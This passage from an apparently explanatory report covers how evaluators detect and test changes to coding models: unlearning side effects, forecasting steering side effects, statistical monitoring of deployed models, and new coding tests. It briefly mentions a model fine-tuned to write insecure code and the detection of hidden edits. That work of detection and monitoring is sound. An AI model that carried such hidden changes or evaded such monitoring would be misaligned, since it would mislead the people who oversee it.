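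The detailed figures also disagree. The text gives 98% for Zephyr-7B, while the chart gives 88%. For a coding model fine-tuned to write insecure code, a table reports 92.2% accuracy on exam subjects but a recall of 63.0%, although the two are the same quantity by definition. The table's combined score fits the lower number. The table also gives MNEME a precision of 91.5%, which would mean about one warning in 12 was false. But random guessing had a precision of 100%, so the test must have contained few or no unaffected subjects to flag by mistake.

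The evidence on code is limited to multiple-choice questions. In Zephyr-7B, unlearning cut the computer security score from 65% to 44%. The college and high-school computer science scores each fell by three points, which is only three questions and could be chance. If a fall that small counts as damage, some of the damage that MNEME had to predict may have been noise.

To adapt the method to programming, an evaluator could train the cross-coder on source code and look for weakened features linked to a language, a library or a habit such as checking for errors. A second cross-coder, trained on the original model and a sham-edited copy, would show how many features weaken without any targeted change. This requires access to the activations and far more computation than comparing outputs, so it makes most sense when the evaluator suspects a hidden change but can't find prompts that reveal it.

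### Forecasting side effects before steering

With steering, the evaluator can look for side effects before making the edit. In August 2026 Ong and colleagues published a way to forecast from unsteered answers alone how steering towards one behaviour will affect another.

They had the original model write between 1,288 and 2,039 answers, and a judging model scored each answer for all 67 behaviours. They then trained a linear probe for each behaviour, a direction r that predicts its score from the activations at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations at that layer from those at the layer where the steering takes place. For a steering direction v, the forecast is

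forecast = (Wv) · r

Steering should increase the other behaviour if the number is positive and reduce it if the number is negative. For example, if Wv is (0.6, −0.3) and r is (0.2, 0.9), the forecast is 0.12 − 0.27 = −0.15, so steering should reduce the behaviour.

A simpler and widely used check measures the angle between two steering vectors, on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. But a single angle can't capture how each vector affects the other's target trait, because those two effects often differ. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

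Among the strongest tenth of forecasts, the predicted direction was right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The angle check did almost as well (66% to 75%), and the difference could be chance, but it needs a working steering vector for the affected behaviour, which doesn't always exist. The strongest forecasts covered only 18% to 23% of the largest side effects, so a behaviour without a strong forecast is not safe to ignore. The size of a side effect depended mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour was to steering in general.

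Several of the 67 behaviours concern code, such as persistence in debugging, making the smallest change and avoiding new libraries. The prompts include coding requests, such as repairing a broken function. But the judging model only read the answers, so a predicted fall in "debugging persistence" doesn't mean that fewer bugs get fixed. One of the researchers also rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. Only four of the 15, none about code, met the target for agreement set in advance. An evaluator could instead train a probe to predict whether a program will pass its tests, but Ong and colleagues did not try this.

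They found that about 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern. Steering towards fuller answers also raised initiative and the use of examples, while steering towards shorter answers lowered both. In the smallest model, steering towards minimal answers lowered the initiative score by 0.90 on a four-point scale. If Claude Code took less initiative, it might skip a check it would otherwise have run, so any edit for brevity is worth testing on long coding tasks.

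### Monitoring a deployed model

A model can also change after release, because the developer updates it or the software around it. The simplest way to detect such changes is to run the same problems at regular intervals, with the same prompts and settings, and compare the results with a baseline.

Testing every day increases false alarms, just as testing many benchmarks does. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. A Bonferroni correction for a year of daily tests solves this, but its stricter threshold makes a small change too hard to detect from a single day's results. Suppose a company runs the same 500 problems every day, with one sample each, and has a 28-day baseline. Only sampling noise matters, because the problems don't change. With an average variance of 0.10 per answer, a day's score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The table shows two-sided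 tests with a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole year.

| Test | Smallest change that raises an alarm | Chance of detecting a 3-point drop per test |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's score | 5.5 points | 4% |
| Each week's average | 2.0 points | 96% |

The weekly test needs no extra answers. If server load also affects the scores, the baseline will vary by more than 1.4 points a day, and the company should base the threshold on the variation it observes.

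Monitoring only works if it covers what users run. None of Anthropic's three changes affected its API, the service through which other programs call the models directly, so running a fixed set of problems through the API would not have detected them. Running short problems through Claude Code would still have missed the deleted reasoning, which affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments also made that fault hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The fixed tests should therefore use the public version of the product and include some long and interrupted sessions.

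A gradual rollout lets a company compare the old and new versions on real work. If it assigns the new version to a random 5% of users, it can compare their rates of complaints, abandoned sessions and rejected changes with everyone else's over the same days. A busy week or a wave of bad publicity then affects both groups, which removes much of the variation that made the reports in March hard to interpret. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for its own rollouts or said how large a loss they could detect.

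### Turning a difference into a coding test

Of these methods, only tests that run programs measure coding ability directly. A higher divergence, a validated hypothesis or a weakened feature shows that the models differ, but the difference may be an improvement, a loss or a matter of taste. To find out which, the evaluator has to write a coding test for that difference.

Suppose the pipeline finds that the edited model's functions return `None` on bad input, while the original model's functions raise an error. The evaluator could write 200 problems that specify how to handle bad input, half requiring an error and half a default value. If the edited model does as well as the original on both halves, its behavior has changed only when the problem doesn't say how to handle bad input. If it fails more often than the original on the problems that require an error, it has become worse at following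 the specification.

The problems must be new because a broad search will always find something that looks bad. Suppose an edit causes no real gain or loss but randomly changes a tenth of the results across 40 categories of 50 problems each. The change in each category's score then has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the worst category will typically appear to have lost nearly ten points. On new problems from that category, the apparent loss would disappear on average. A real loss would remain, and the evaluator can test for it with the paired methods described earlier.

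The same search can also reveal gains. In Pope and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reasoned step by step, as expected, but it also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and emphasized honesty more. They suggest that it picked this up from DeepSeek-R1, whose own training relied heavily on human feedback. Evaluators can easily miss such gains if they check only for damage. MNEME's exam experiment, for instance, tested its predictions only against subjects in which the model had got worse.

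For coding, the pool needs problems that the original model rarely solves, so that there is room for a gain. Suppose the original model solves 2 of 100 hard problems and the edited model solves 10, gaining nine and losing one. The two-sided McNemar p-value is 0.02, which justifies a second test on new problems of the same kind. If the second test also shows a gain and the problems involve finding or exploiting security flaws, the developer should also repeat any safety evaluation that relied on the original model's weakness at such problems.
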